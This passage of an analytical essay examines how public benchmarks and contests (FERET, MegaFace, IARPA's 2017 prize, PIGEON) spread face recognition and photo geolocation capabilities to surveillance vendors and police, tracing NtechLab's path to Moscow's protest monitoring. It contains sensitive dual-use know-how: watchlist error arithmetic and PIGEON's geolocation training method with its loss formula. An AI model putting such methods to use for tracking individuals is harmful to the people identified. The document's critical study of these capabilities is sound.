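# Public benchmarks and competitions as channels for dual-use AI capabilities

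## What is a public benchmark, and what makes one dual-use?

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed task with a dataset and a score, which researchers use to compare methods. A competition, or challenge, adds a deadline, a ranking and often a prize. Much of the progress in speech recognition and computer vision since the 1980s has come through such contests. Some of them set tasks that police forces, border agencies and armies also want done, such as recognising a face, working out where somebody took a photograph, following a person from one camera to the next, and finding vehicles in aerial images. Such a benchmark is dual-use because the capability it measures serves both accepted civilian purposes and harmful or coercive ones, here mainly surveillance and military targeting.

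*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a benchmark into four parts: a learning problem, a standard dataset, a metric, and a leaderboard that publicly ranks entries by score. The dataset consists of a training set and a test set. Entrants build their models on the training set, which includes the correct answers. The organiser scores the models on the test set and usually hides at least its answers, since a model that has seen them can memorise them.

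Benchmarks differ in how much they make public. Some organisers publish everything, including the test set. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, treats this as normal practice in the field, although statisticians advise against it. Other organisers publish the training data but keep the test data private, and a few publish only the task and the scores.

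In the usual online format, described in Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015), teams submit repeatedly, and the leaderboard shows each team's best result so far on the hidden data. Teams could end up fitting the quirks of that data, so Kaggle, a platform that hosts such contests, decides the final ranking on a separate test set that it uses only once. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the two rankings across more than a hundred Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. A rising score therefore usually reflects a real gain at the task, at least on data of the same kind.

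### Origins in government testing

Benchmarking began as a way to choose computers, before anyone ranked learning algorithms. Purchasers ran a benchmark program on several machines to see which one suited them, as *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) recounts. Public agencies particularly needed standard tests because they had to compare vendors fairly and thoroughly, according to *More than Marketing?* (2024).

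AI research adopted benchmarks because one of its funders, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), wanted to know what it was getting. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose work DARPA supported, asked a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. Researchers kept failing to deliver on promises of that scale, and DARPA had no good way to tell whether anything had improved. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, DARPA responded in the late 1980s by adopting the common task framework, which combines a concrete problem, open training data, and scoring on data the entrants have not seen. Fred Jelinek at IBM had been developing the same idea since the mid-1980s. Speech recognition and machine translation were the first fields to use the framework, and researchers in them found that they could now test a change as soon as they had made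 it.

The Face Recognition Technology programme, or FERET, followed in September 1993. The Pentagon's counterdrug technology programme sponsored it through DARPA, and the Army Research Laboratory ran the tests. *FERET (Face Recognition Technology) Recognition Algorithm Development and Test Results* (Phillips, Rauss and Der, 1996) gives the programme's primary mission as face recognition to "assist security, intelligence, and law enforcement personnel". It describes two scenarios. In the first, an electronic mug book, an officer submits a surveillance photo and the system displays the 20 most similar faces on file, leaving the decision to the officer. In the second, a camera watches a doorway, a border crossing or an airport jetway for a small number of wanted people. Further down, the paper lists cash machines and driving licences as other possible uses.

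Before FERET, research groups were reporting better than 95% correct recognition, usually on their own collections of fewer than 50 people, and nobody could compare the results. *About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021), a survey of more than 100 face datasets, puts the cost of the FERET dataset at $6.5 million. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, followed FERET in 2000 with its Face Recognition Vendor Test, now the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. By Raji and Fried's count, the test grew from 13,872 images of about 1,462 people in 2000 to 30.2 million images of 14.4 million people in 2013.

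### One round of a contest

FERET's third test, which began in September 1996, shows how a round works. *The FERET Evaluation Methodology for Face-Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Moon and colleagues, 1998) describes the task, which was to take a photograph of an unknown person (a probe) and find the same person in a collection of known faces (a gallery). Over three years, photographers had taken 14,126 images of 1,199 people, in 1,564 sets. The organisers released 503 sets to researchers as development data and withheld the rest.

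Entrants had to finish training before the test began. One of the organisers then visited each group, which had three days to run its software on 3,323 known images and 3,816 queries. Every image had a random name, so that no program could use file names to match images or tell that two pictures showed the same person. The software had to return a similarity score for each query paired with each known image, about 12.7 million scores. The organisers could later use these scores to work out how each algorithm would have done on any gallery they assembled from the images.

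The published results covered 12 algorithms, including two simple baselines built by the organisers. On a gallery of 1,196 people, the best fully automatic system put the right person first for 87% of same-day photographs in September 1996 and 95% in March 1997. The best score in the first test, in August 1994, was 78% on a gallery of 317. Photographs taken on a different date were much harder to match, and the University of Southern California's algorithm stayed at 57–58% on them between 1995 and 1997.

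The ranking varied with the people in the gallery, which a single table doesn't show. When Phillips and colleagues split the gallery into smaller groups of about 200 people, one University of Maryland algorithm ranked from third to ninth on the different-date photographs, depending on the group.

### The scores

FERET's main measure was the rank-1 identification rate, the share of probes for which the closest match in the gallery was the right person. The rank-k rate counts a success whenever the right person is among the k closest matches. If 80 probes out of 100 have the right face in the top five, the rank-5 rate is 0.8. In FERET's identification test, every person in a probe image was also in the gallery, so the rank-1 rate could not measure how often a system would match a person who was not in the gallery to someone who was.

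Other scores reveal that mistake, and they depend on the difference between two tasks. Face verification asks whether two images show the same person, as a phone does when it unlocks. Face identification searches a gallery for a match. In verification, the system computes the similarity of two images and accepts the pair if it reaches a threshold. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that the system wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate, so neither means much without the other. An algorithm that is good at one task may not be as good at the other. In the March 1997 FERET test, the University of Southern California's algorithm did better overall at identification, while the University of Maryland's did better at verification.

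Even a very low false match rate can produce frequent errors when a search covers many faces. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* models a search of N faces as N separate comparisons, so the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, where FMR is the false match rate. With a rate of one in a million and a gallery of a million faces, a search produces one false match on average and has about a 63% chance of producing at least one. Lowering that chance to 1% would require a false match rate of about one in a hundred million.

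The model does not fit a significant minority of search algorithms, which do not work by separate comparisons. Some of these hold the false positive rate steady as the gallery grows. False match rates also differ by age, sex and country of birth, so the risk to each person depends partly on who else is in the gallery.

The same arithmetic applies to watchlists. Suppose 100,000 travellers pass a camera that compares each with a list of 1,000 suspects, at the same false match rate of one in a million. That makes 100 million comparisons and about 100 false alerts. If three people on the list walk by and the system catches all three, 97% of its alerts are still wrong. Raji and Fried cite eight London trials between 2016 and 2018 in which 96% of the identifications were false, and similar base rates may explain part of that. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance,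 Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to face recognition errors, as of March 2026.

Geolocation means working out where a photograph was taken from what it shows, without location metadata. It is scored differently, by the share of guesses that fall within 1, 25 and 200 km of the true location, or roughly the right neighbourhood, city and region. These shares take no account of confidence, so a model whose confidence scores separated its good guesses from its bad ones would score no higher, even though it would be far more useful to an investigator.

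### How a contest spreads a capability

Diffusion is the spread of a capability to actors who did not develop it. Uplift is a narrower term for how much more an actor can do with a released resource than without it. A company that downloads a public face dataset takes part in diffusion. If it already owned a larger and better collection, its uplift may be close to zero, but confirming this requires estimating what it could have done without the download. A contest can contribute to either diffusion or uplift in six ways: it defines the task, supplies labelled data, gives feedback through scores, leaves behind code and weights, certifies vendors to buyers, and brings in money and talent.

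Defining a benchmark's task settles what a whole field works on. Raji and Fried found that whoever creates and pays for a face dataset strongly influences the task, and that government sponsors had backed face recognition from the start for criminal investigation and surveillance. The FERET dataset, for example, turned searching a police mug book into a problem that university groups could work on without any contact with the police.

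A benchmark's labelled data can reach more groups than take part in its contest. FERET's organisers controlled access fairly tightly, approving American researchers case by case, and just over 50 had access by May 1996. Two decades later, NIST ran an open face challenge, IJB-A, with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. NIST concluded that the challenge did not track the state of the art effectively, because most groups using the images never submitted results. NIST stopped distributing IJB-A and its two successors in March 2023.

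An organiser can give developers feedback without releasing the test data. Developers may send an algorithm to NIST's vendor test at any time and usually get results within two weeks, but the test photographs never leave the agency. Those results may be more useful than another dataset to a company that has plenty of data but no trustworthy way to check its progress. Phillips and colleagues credited the FERET tests with a significant contribution to face recognition, and scores did rise from one test to the next. But the researchers had no comparison group, and some of the improvement would surely have happened without the tests.

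Contests also leave tools behind. NIST's speech transcription campaigns established scoring procedures, file formats and software that researchers still use widely, according to *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025). A large software ecosystem grew up around ImageNet, the image-classification benchmark at the centre of the deep learning boom of the 2010s. Entrants may also publish pretrained weights, the stored parameters of a finished model. Of all a contest's outputs, these take the least skill to reuse, because anyone who has them can run the model without training it.

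Certification is the easiest route to document, because vendors advertise it. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a supplier to government agencies, announced that it had placed first in most scenarios of NIST's identification test, including a search of 12 million mugshot identities. ROC (2025), an American competitor, had promoted its results for border checks and "massive investigative searches". NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) states that naming a product does not imply recommendation or endorsement.

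A good rank can still give an obscure firm standing. *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) reported the rapid rise of TrueSight Laboratories, a "mystery American developer", on the identification leaderboard. A month later NIST tightened its entry rules, and newcomers must now reach a minimum accuracy in verification before they can enter the identification test (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*). This evidence shows that vendors expect government buyers to care about rankings, though it doesn't prove that a ranking has decided a particular sale.

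The effects of money and talent are harder to trace. FERET's first phase funded five contracts to develop algorithms, and Raji and Fried credit the combination of dataset, competitions and research funding with sparking academic interest in face recognition. In 2017, NIST's Face Recognition Prize Challenge received 41 algorithms from 16 developers. Part of the task was to match faces in surveillance video against galleries of up to 691,000 portraits.

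### Benign framing

The FERET report made the programme's purpose clear. The purpose of many later benchmarks is harder to identify, because their organisers describe them in the neutral language of research. Benign framing is a gap between the purpose organisers state for a task and the uses its score rewards.

NIST's telephone speech challenge is a mild case of a dual-use benchmark. *The NIST CTS Speaker Recognition Challenge* (2022) lists three objectives, which are to measure the current state of the technology, give researchers a common test bed, and support the development of new ideas. The task is to decide whether a specified person is talking in a given recording. A bank can use this capability to confirm a caller's identity, and an agency can use it to sort through intercepted calls.

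Such a gap can arise even when organisers act in good faith. They write for researchers, who want to know what is technically new, and a score has to leave out context to compare methods. A rank-1 rate is calculated the same way whether the gallery holds a firm's employees or people who attended a protest. The formula does not include consent, the purpose of the search or who runs it. Raji and Fried found in their survey that system testing rarely included explicit reflection on the harm a task might do.

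A leaderboard score does not, however, establish a surveillance capability by itself. A score supports conclusions about new data drawn from the same source as the test data, and Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that any broader claim needs further assumptions, with evidence for each. This applies as much to a critic who calls a benchmark a surveillance tool as to a vendor who calls an algorithm ready for use on the street. Model rankings seem to carry over best. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay reports that rankings on ImageNet transfer well to many other datasets, while accuracy figures do not. If the same held for face recognition, an agency could use a public ranking to choose a product even though the accuracy figures would not hold on its own cameras. That can't be taken for granted, because FERET's Maryland algorithm ranked third on one gallery and ninth on another.

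## Did face recognition contests help companies that sell surveillance?

Artem Kukharenko started the face recognition company NtechLab in Moscow in 2015. Within three years it had come first in two international contests, and Moscow's police later detained protesters with the help of a camera system that the company had worked on. The order of events suggests that the contests helped NtechLab, though a company good enough to win them might have sold the same software without entering. The public record shows fairly well how much the contests' training data and prize money added to what NtechLab already had, but much less well how much the contests added to its reputation.

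### How MegaFace worked

By 2015 the standard face recognition test, Labeled Faces in the Wild, no longer separated good systems from very good ones. It held 13,000 photos of about 5,000 people, and eleven methods had scored above 99% on it in roughly a year. *The MegaFace Benchmark*, by Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues at the University of Washington, made the problem harder by adding about a million distractors, which are faces in the gallery that are never the right answer. The group extracted these faces, which belonged to some 690,000 people, from a Yahoo collection of 100 million Flickr photos.

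For each search, the organisers placed one photo of a known person among the distractors and looked for it with another photo of the same person. The search succeeded if the software ranked the hidden photo first. They repeated this with 10 distractors, then 100, and so on up to a million, and plotted the share of successful searches (the rank-1 rate) against gallery size. FaceScrub supplied 50 photos each of 80 celebrities, enough for 196,000 searches (80 × 50 × 49) at each gallery size. FG-NET supplied 975 photos of 82 other known people, some taken more than 40 years apart.

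The leading systems all scored above 95% on the celebrities with 10 distractors, but with a million, the entries ranged from 34% to 73% and the organisers' two simple baselines fell below 10%. The larger gallery revealed differences that the older test had hidden. As in FERET, the right person was always in the gallery, so the curves do not cover false matches for people who were not in it.

Entrants downloaded the images, ran their own software on them and sent back only the features, the list of numbers the software computes for each face. This let companies compete without handing over an algorithm. It also meant that the contest, unlike NIST's vendor test, had to give entrants the face images.

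In its 2016 announcement, the University of Washington publicly described possible uses for the results. The uses it listed included unlocking phones and helping police who have a single photo of a suspect search images from a subway platform or an airport.

### Private photos and supplied photos

Entrants in the 2015 challenge could train on anything except the two collections of known people. Google used more than 500 million photos of over 10 million people, NtechLab used 18.4 million photos of 200,000 people, and 3DiVi, another company, used 240,000 photos of 5,000 people. NtechLab also entered a smaller model trained on 494,414 public photos of celebrities. It scored 58.2% on FaceScrub with a million distractors, 15 points below the company's main entry. The private photos probably account for most of the gap, although the two models may have differed in other ways.

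The organisers then ran MF2, a challenge in which entrants could train only on the same 4,753,320 faces of 672,057 people, again from Flickr (Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, 2017, *Level Playing Field for Million Scale Face Recognition*). The faces weren't labelled by name, so the organisers took 40 million faces from 130,154 Flickr accounts and used a publicly available face recognition model to group similar faces within each account. They treated each group of three or more as one person, which meant that an existing open model had in effect produced the training data for new ones. When they tested the method on photos with known identities, about 98% of the faces in a group belonged together.

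Many accounts of MegaFace treat its two releases as one. The dataset of 672,000 people that newspapers describe is MF2, which the university planned to release towards the end of summer 2016, so nobody could have trained on it for the 2015 ranking.

Three entrants took part in both challenges, so comparing their results gives a rough idea of how much the supplied data helped. The table shows their rank-1 rates with a million distractors.

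| Entrant | FaceScrub, own choice of data | FaceScrub, MF2 data | FG-NET, own choice of data | FG-NET, MF2 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DiVi | 33.7% | 57.0% | 15.8% | 35.8% |
| SphereFace | 75.8% | 58.9% | 47.6% | 38.2% |
| GRCCV | 77.1% | 75.8% | 24.8% | 21.0% |

3DiVi gained more than 20 points on the celebrity photos, while the two entrants that were already doing well lost between 1 and 17. The comparison is loose, because MF2 used a fresh set of distractors and 3DiVi may have improved its algorithm in the meantime. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if free data most helps groups that have little of their own. GRCCV, restricted to free photos, scored 75.8%, roughly matching the best results from private photos, at least on celebrities. Free photos could therefore help small surveillance vendors as well as university laboratories.

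### NtechLab after the 2015 ranking

NtechLab's main entry was "better than Google" on only one of the two collections. With a million distractors, it found the right celebrity in 73.3% of searches, against 70.5% for Google's FaceNet. On FG-NET, where the software had to match people across ages, Google led by 74.6% to 52.7%. More than 100 groups had registered, but only five had uploaded complete results by the deadline.

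The publicity left most of this out. Identity Week's *Russian startup wins US face recognition competition* reported that NtechLab beat more than 100 rival solutions. Kukharenko's slide presentation on NIST's website, *Real time planetary scale face recognition system*, listed the victory over FaceNet first among his algorithm's advantages and said that more than 100 teams took part. Soon after the ranking appeared, he had told a trade publication that the company was planning commercial products and considering outside investment, according to Biometric Update's *Russian startup tops UW facial recognition challenge*.

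The best-known product was FindFace, which NtechLab launched in February 2016. A user could photograph a stranger and search for that person's profile on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. According to Global Voices, the developers presented it as a way to make friends. It became popular in March, after a software engineer described using it to find two women he had photographed on a street six years earlier.

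Kukharenko's slides describe a search index of 250 million profile photos of 90 million people, which answered a query in half a second on five rented servers. He put its rank-1 accuracy at 60%, compared with 73% for a million photos. If that is right, the MegaFace curve had been a fair guide to how the software would perform on a real population. He also wrote that Russian police were using FindFace, and that officers in the Udmurt Republic had found a suspect in more than half of their cold cases. These claims about police use come from the company and are based on emails from its users, but they place that use before the 2017 prizes.

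### The 2017 prizes

The Face Recognition Prize Challenge resembled surveillance much more closely than MegaFace had. IARPA offered $50,000 in prizes, and NIST tested the 41 entries between June and September 2017. Developers from any country could enter, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Prize Challenge 2017*. *The 2017 IARPA Face Recognition Prize Challenge (FRPC)* (Grother, Ngan and colleagues, 2017) describes the target as photos of people "unaware of, and not cooperating with, the collection". For the identification prize, entries compared faces cropped from video of people walking through a travel concourse with a gallery of portraits of 691,282 people.

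IARPA also rejected the rank-1 score. A camera watching a crowd mostly sees people who are not on any list, so a useful system has to stay silent about them. The organisers used two error rates, both of which depend on the similarity threshold:

- False negative identification rate = 1 − (searches that return the right person at or above the threshold ÷ all searches for people in the gallery)
- False positive identification rate = searches that return anybody at or above the threshold ÷ all searches for people not in the gallery

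NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that it raised a false alarm in at most one in 1,000 searches for people who were not in the gallery, then compared how many people each algorithm missed. With 79,403 such searches, this allowed each algorithm about 79 false alarms.

Yitu Technology, a Chinese start-up, won the $25,000 identification prize with a miss rate of 20.4%. NtechLab ranked the correct person first more often, but many of those matches scored below the required threshold. Under MegaFace's rule, NtechLab would also have won this prize. IARPA's stricter rule rewarded the capability that a watchlist needs, and every entrant could see that the agency wanted it.

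NtechLab won the other two prizes, including $20,000 for verification on news photographs. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, its algorithm still rejected 22% of same-person pairs, which Grother and colleagues call intolerable for access control but a strong result for photos taken without the subject's cooperation. In the trade press, Identity Week's *Russian and Chinese firms win face recognition contest* gave a more favorable picture, crediting FindFace with matching a face correctly 99.9% of the time. The $5,000 speed prize went to a second NtechLab algorithm, which searched the whole gallery in about 0.6 milliseconds and took only three times as long to search one 30 times larger. NtechLab had been selling fast search over huge collections since FindFace.

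### From the prizes to Moscow's cameras

NtechLab's chief executive, Mikhail Ivanov, said that winning the competition could help the company get contracts with public safety agencies and security firms around the world, according to IBTimes UK's *Russian tech firm wins US intelligence agency's facial recognition software competition*. Route Fifty's *Facial recognition improving 'at breakneck speeds'* (2017) reported that he had also said law enforcement was already using the software.

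Moscow announced its face recognition network in the same year. According to an extract from a Reuters investigation posted on beSpacific, a research blog, the network had 160,000 cameras, with just over 3,000 connected to face recognition at the start. IARPA did not award its prizes until that November. If NtechLab was a supplier from the beginning, the prizes came too late to help it win the work, although the 2015 ranking could have helped.

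NtechLab grew quickly after that. *Kremlin Leaks* (Carlson, Laine and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company's software monitored 1.8 million visitors during the 2018 football World Cup. In 2019 Rostec, the Russian state defence group, announced that the armed forces and special forces would use the software. NtechLab said its system was running in 60 Russian regions by October 2023, up from five in 2021. Leaked budget documents show that the presidential administration set aside at least 11.2 billion roubles (more than €111 million) for a video surveillance platform in 2024–2026, with over 80 million roubles a year for an NtechLab licence.

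Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that Moscow's cameras played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with the aid of US tech* (Masri) describes the case of Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee who stood alone in a Moscow square with an anti-war poster. Just over a week later, police stopped him in a metro station on his way to a protest and told him that the face recognition system had flagged him.

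In July 2023 the European Union imposed sanctions on NtechLab because the company had worked with the city's information technology department on the system, which police had used to detain journalists and opposition activists and to track down men avoiding the draft (Council of the European Union, *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1495*, 2023). NtechLab told Reuters that it had stopped supplying the metro in 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Russia allegedly using facial recognition to preventatively detain protesters*. Kukharenko told Carlson and colleagues that the founders had given up their shares and cut all ties with the company. They had also signed a petition against the war.

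### What the contests added

Data is the easiest contribution to rule out. NtechLab had its 18.4 million photos before MegaFace began, and MegaFace's million distractor images would have been a poor substitute because they had no identity labels. A company spokesman said that NtechLab deleted MegaFace after the challenge and had never trained "the main build" of its algorithm on the images. That doesn't exclude training other builds on them, but the company had little reason to want the data. The 2017 challenge gave entrants no access to the test images. NtechLab found more help with training elsewhere. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* (2024) links it and Tevian, another supplier to Moscow's system, to Toloka, an online platform where gig workers had been doing tasks to train face recognition since at least 2019.

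The prize money hardly mattered either. NtechLab received $25,000 in 2017, and Biometric Update reports that it won $40,000 in total from IARPA contests. RUSSOFT's *Russian tycoon and telecom executive back “better-than-Google” face recognition* (2017) reported a $1.5 million funding round that May, before any of the 2017 prizes. In 2020 the company announced $15 million from an Abu Dhabi fund and a Russian state fund.

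MegaFace was more useful as a way to measure the algorithm. In his slides, Kukharenko complained that many algorithms were nearly perfect on Labeled Faces in the Wild and that the field needed a bigger dataset. MegaFace provided one, along with a direct comparison with Google that a new company could not have arranged on its own. Whether he used the results to improve the algorithm is unknown. The winning entry was trained before he saw its score, so the contest revealed a capability that already existed.

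The contests probably helped most by improving companies' reputations. The MegaFace ranking gave NtechLab, which had no track record, a simple claim that investors and buyers could understand. EWDN's *Russian billionnaire invests in face recognition technology*, covering the same funding round, reported the MegaFace win under the heading "Better than Google". But the investors did not publish their reasons, and by then FindFace, NtechLab's app that could identify strangers on the street, had been famous in Russia for a year. The app was a better advertisement than any leaderboard, and NtechLab could have built it without MegaFace.

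The EU sanctioned Tevian on the same day as NtechLab, for the same work on Moscow's system, but Tevian appears neither in the first MegaFace results nor among the 16 developers in the 2017 challenge. Evidently, a company did not need those prizes to work for the city. The prizes may still have helped NtechLab win a larger share of the business, or win it sooner, but nobody has published the procurement records that would settle this.

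Public benchmarks also had a broader effect that no single company's history would reveal. Grother and colleagues list them among the things that had recently revolutionised face recognition, along with huge collections of faces from the web, free software, faster processors and an active research literature. NtechLab benefited from all of these whether or not it entered a contest. Its smaller MegaFace model, which scored 58.2% on FaceScrub, shows what a company could achieve with public photos.

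### Yitu

Much less is known about how Yitu used its win. Biometric Update's *Yitu Tech ranks first in ID accuracy at Face Recognition Prize Challenge* called the result an endorsement of the company's algorithms, despite NIST's usual disclaimer. Yitu later promoted its position in NIST's regular vendor test. In China Daily's *Chinese AI teams win big in global facial recognition competition*, a Yitu scientist took the ranking to mean that a machine could recognise individuals among ten million samples almost without error.

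*China racing for AI military edge over U.S* (Stewart, 2017) reported that an American think tank had cited Yitu's prize in a study of how China's armed forces might exploit the country's progress in AI. The think tank used the contest as evidence of what a Chinese company could already do, which doesn't show that the contest made the company more capable. Yitu never had the test images, and its $25,000 would not have paid for much research. Like NtechLab, it mainly gained a credential from a US government agency.

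### Who asked for MegaFace

NtechLab may have had little use for MegaFace's photos, but thousands of others asked for them. The University of Washington licensed the dataset only for non-commercial research and education. Company employees had to accept the terms on their employer's behalf, and the university could end a researcher's access at any time. Enforcing these terms would have required checking what people did with the files. *How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology*, a New York Times article republished by IGPA, a University of Illinois institute, reports that the newspaper requested access in 2019 and received it within a minute.

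Harvey (2021), in *MegaFace*, found that 69% of the 3,311,471 photos behind the training set had Creative Commons licences that prohibited commercial use. All the licences required credit to the photographer, which he says the dataset did not give. A university spokesman told the New York Times that the researchers had tried to honour the licences by giving each photo a number that linked to the photographer's Flickr account. Journalists used those numbers to trace the photographers and, through them, some of the children in the pictures.

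Many of the people and organisations that asked for the data appear in the university's records, which a New York Times reporter obtained under freedom of information law. Harvey lists Europol, Danish and Turkish police, the Chinese camera maker Hikvision, Huawei, the Russian security contractor StilSoft, and Hoan Ton-That, chief executive of the face search company Clearview AI. He also cites the newspaper's finding that the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, the CIA's investment arm In-Q-Tel and the Chinese surveillance company Megvii had downloaded the data.

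A request for the data shows only that someone was interested in it. The requester may never have downloaded the files, which ran to 910 gigabytes in the larger version. Of those who did, some will have looked at a few folders, some will have run the benchmark to see how their software compared, and some may have trained a product on the faces. Only that last group gained new capability from the data, and the request records don't identify them. A police force might also have wanted the photos to test software before buying it, and the test could just as well have led it to reject a bad product.

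The evidence is stronger for a few organisations. SenseTime, a Chinese company whose technology the authorities have used to monitor Uyghurs, funded MegaAge, a 2017 dataset that reworked MegaFace photos to study facial ageing. Harvey also found a 2018 Chinese patent that describes experiments on MegaFace and reproduces some of its photos. SenseTime's marketing chief told the New York Times that the company's researchers had used MegaFace only for academic purposes, because results are comparable only when everyone uses the same data. This is plausible but hard to check from outside. Once researchers have learned from a dataset which methods work, their company can use those methods on its own photos without breaking the licence.

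### NIST rankings as a sales credential

For several years companies advertised their MegaFace scores, much as NtechLab had. Biometric Update carried announcements of 83.29% from Tencent and over 93% from IntelliVision. Companies have since turned to advertising their results on NIST's vendor test, which has an advantage for buyers because companies cannot tune their software on the test photos. IDEMIA, for example, announced its first places in August 2026.

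A company can look better or worse on a leaderboard depending on which column a reader looks at. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, a talk at a NIST conference in April 2025, Klare (2025) pointed out that NIST's verification leaderboard covers seven sets of photos but sorts companies by only one, which compares visa photos with border photos. He said most people treat that default order as the ranking. One company was listed fifth although it had the second-lowest average error across all seven sets. Only two companies were in the top ten on every set. Klare works for ROC, which competes on this leaderboard, so he has an interest in how NIST sorts it, but anyone can check his point against the published table.

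He also compared the ten best recent algorithms with the ten best that were more than three years old. Accuracy had barely changed on police mugshots, while errors had fallen by a factor of about 1.5 on the visa and border photos. The biggest improvement was on faces turned over 45 degrees from the camera, the sort of image a camera gets when nobody is posing, where errors had fallen by a factor of more than 3. Several algorithms could now take a profile view and rank the right person first about 95% of the time in a database of 1.6 million. In 2017, most entrants in the prize challenge had failed on profile views.

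Klare concluded that accuracy no longer needs to be the deciding factor for agencies buying these systems. He argued that dozens of companies offer top-tier performance, so buyers can give more weight to cost, customer support, hardware and trustworthiness. If he is right, ranking first is weaker evidence of a better product than it was in 2017, though vendors still advertise it.

His advice to NIST shows where public tests are still useful to the industry. Although ROC has its own engineers and data, he asked the agency to add a continuing benchmark for faces in unconstrained conditions, using a video test set NIST already had. He said the effect would be critical.

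## How did guessing where a photo was taken become a police tool?

GeoSpy, an American program that estimates where a photo was taken, seems to have started from published research, whereas NtechLab had its own photos and algorithm before it entered any contest. GeoSpy's founder, Dan Heinen, says he read a paper on photo geolocation and built his own version in a few days. The paper was probably about PIGEON, a Stanford University system whose developers had published their method but withheld the trained model for fear of misuse. By February 2026, police in Los Angeles and Miami-Dade County had bought access to GeoSpy.

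### Matching holiday photos

In 2008, James Hays and Alexei Efros built IM2GPS, the first modern attempt to locate photos from anywhere in the world. It compared the general features of a photo, such as colour and texture, with those of 6.5 million Flickr pictures that carried coordinates, and returned the coordinates of the closest match. It could therefore try to locate a beach or a forest as well as a famous building. *PlaNet* (Weyand, Kostrikov and Philbin, 2016) estimates from the original graph that about 12% of IM2GPS's guesses on 237 test photos fell within 25 km of the true location. In his doctoral thesis, Hays (2009) credits the US National Science Foundation and Google with funding his research.

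MediaEval, an initiative that sets shared research tasks on photos, video and sound, then ran a yearly contest called the Placing Task from 2010 to 2016, according to SIGMM Records' *MediaEval Multimedia Evaluation Benchmark*. *Automatic Tagging and Geotagging in Video Collections and Communities* (Larson, Soleymani and colleagues, 2011) describes the first round, in which entrants received 5,091 Flickr videos with known coordinates and had to locate another 5,125, uploaded by different people. The organisers had in mind a user who wants to put personal videos on a map without much effort. Only about 4% of Flickr images had coordinates at the time. The European Union paid for the research through a network called PetaMedia, and another project, Glocal, helped to organise the task.

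Many entrants located videos more accurately from the text users had written than from the images. A team from the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley took each tag on a video, checked where other items with that tag came from, and picked the tag whose items were clustered most tightly. The method worked best when the team searched only other uploads by the same person, placing 41% of the videos within 1 km and 74% within 100 km. This is a clear case of benign framing, because the organisers had described a convenience for people sorting their own videos, but the score also rewarded a way of working out where a particular person had been.

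American intelligence agencies wanted the same capability, and their funding overlapped with open research almost from the beginning. In 2011 IARPA, the research agency that later ran the face recognition prize challenge, publicly invited proposals for Finder, a programme to work out where on land photos and videos were taken. According to the announcement in SAM Daily (2011), which republishes US government contract notices, IARPA expected universities and companies from around the world to take part and encouraged them to publish in academic journals.

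### PlaNet's map cells

In 2016 Weyand and colleagues divided the world into cells and trained a neural network to pick the cell where a photo was taken. They split any cell that contained more than 10,000 photos and dropped those with fewer than 50, which left 26,263 cells, small in cities and large in the countryside. Training on 91 million photos from the web took two and a half months on 200 processor cores. Two of the three authors worked at Google, and the paper lists no outside funder.

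The network gives every cell a probability, so it can represent uncertainty. For a photo of a fjord, it might split the probability between Norway and New Zealand. Weyand and colleagues also tested PlaNet against ten well-travelled people at GeoGuessr, an online game in which players see a Google Street View scene and mark its location on a map. PlaNet won 28 of 50 rounds. Its median error was 1,132 km, compared with 2,321 km for the people, and both errors were too large to be much use for finding someone.

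The photo album experiment is more relevant to surveillance. A picture of a croissant could come from anywhere, but if the next picture in the album shows the Eiffel Tower, it probably comes from Paris. When Weyand and colleagues let the network use the rest of an album, the share of photos it placed within 1 km rose from 14.9% to 32.0%. An investigator with someone's whole social media account has similar context for each photo.

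### PIGEON, step by step

In *PIGEON* (2023), Haas, Skreta and colleagues kept the idea of choosing among cells but changed almost everything else. They posted a preprint in July 2023 and presented the work at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, in 2024. For training, they collected 100,000 random locations from GeoGuessr, each with four Street View images facing different directions.

They first drew the cells along administrative borders. Road markings and street signs change at national borders, and many regional borders follow rivers or mountain ranges, so a cell with real borders tends to look more uniform than a rectangle. The program merges neighbouring districts until each cell has enough training photos, but never across countries. Where a district has too many photos, as in a big city, the program groups them into clusters and divides the district around those.

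The next change was to the training labels. A standard classifier gets a label of 1 for the correct cell and 0 for all the others, so during training a guess in the next town counts as just as wrong as a guess on another continent. PIGEON's labels fall off with distance instead. For photo n and cell i, the label is:

y(n,i) = exp(−[Hav(g_i, x_n) − Hav(g_n, x_n)] / τ)

Here x_n is the photo's true location, g_i is the centre of cell i, g_n is the centre of the correct cell, and Hav is the distance in kilometres over the Earth's surface. The constant τ, which is 75 for PIGEON, sets how fast the labels fall with distance. The correct cell still gets a label of 1. A cell whose centre is 75 km farther from the photo than the correct cell's centre gets about 0.37, and one 300 km farther gets about 0.02. The training loss is −Σ y(n,i) log p(n,i), summed over all cells, where p(n,i) is the model's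 probability for cell i. The loss is therefore lower when the model puts some probability on a neighbouring cell than when it puts the same probability on a distant one.

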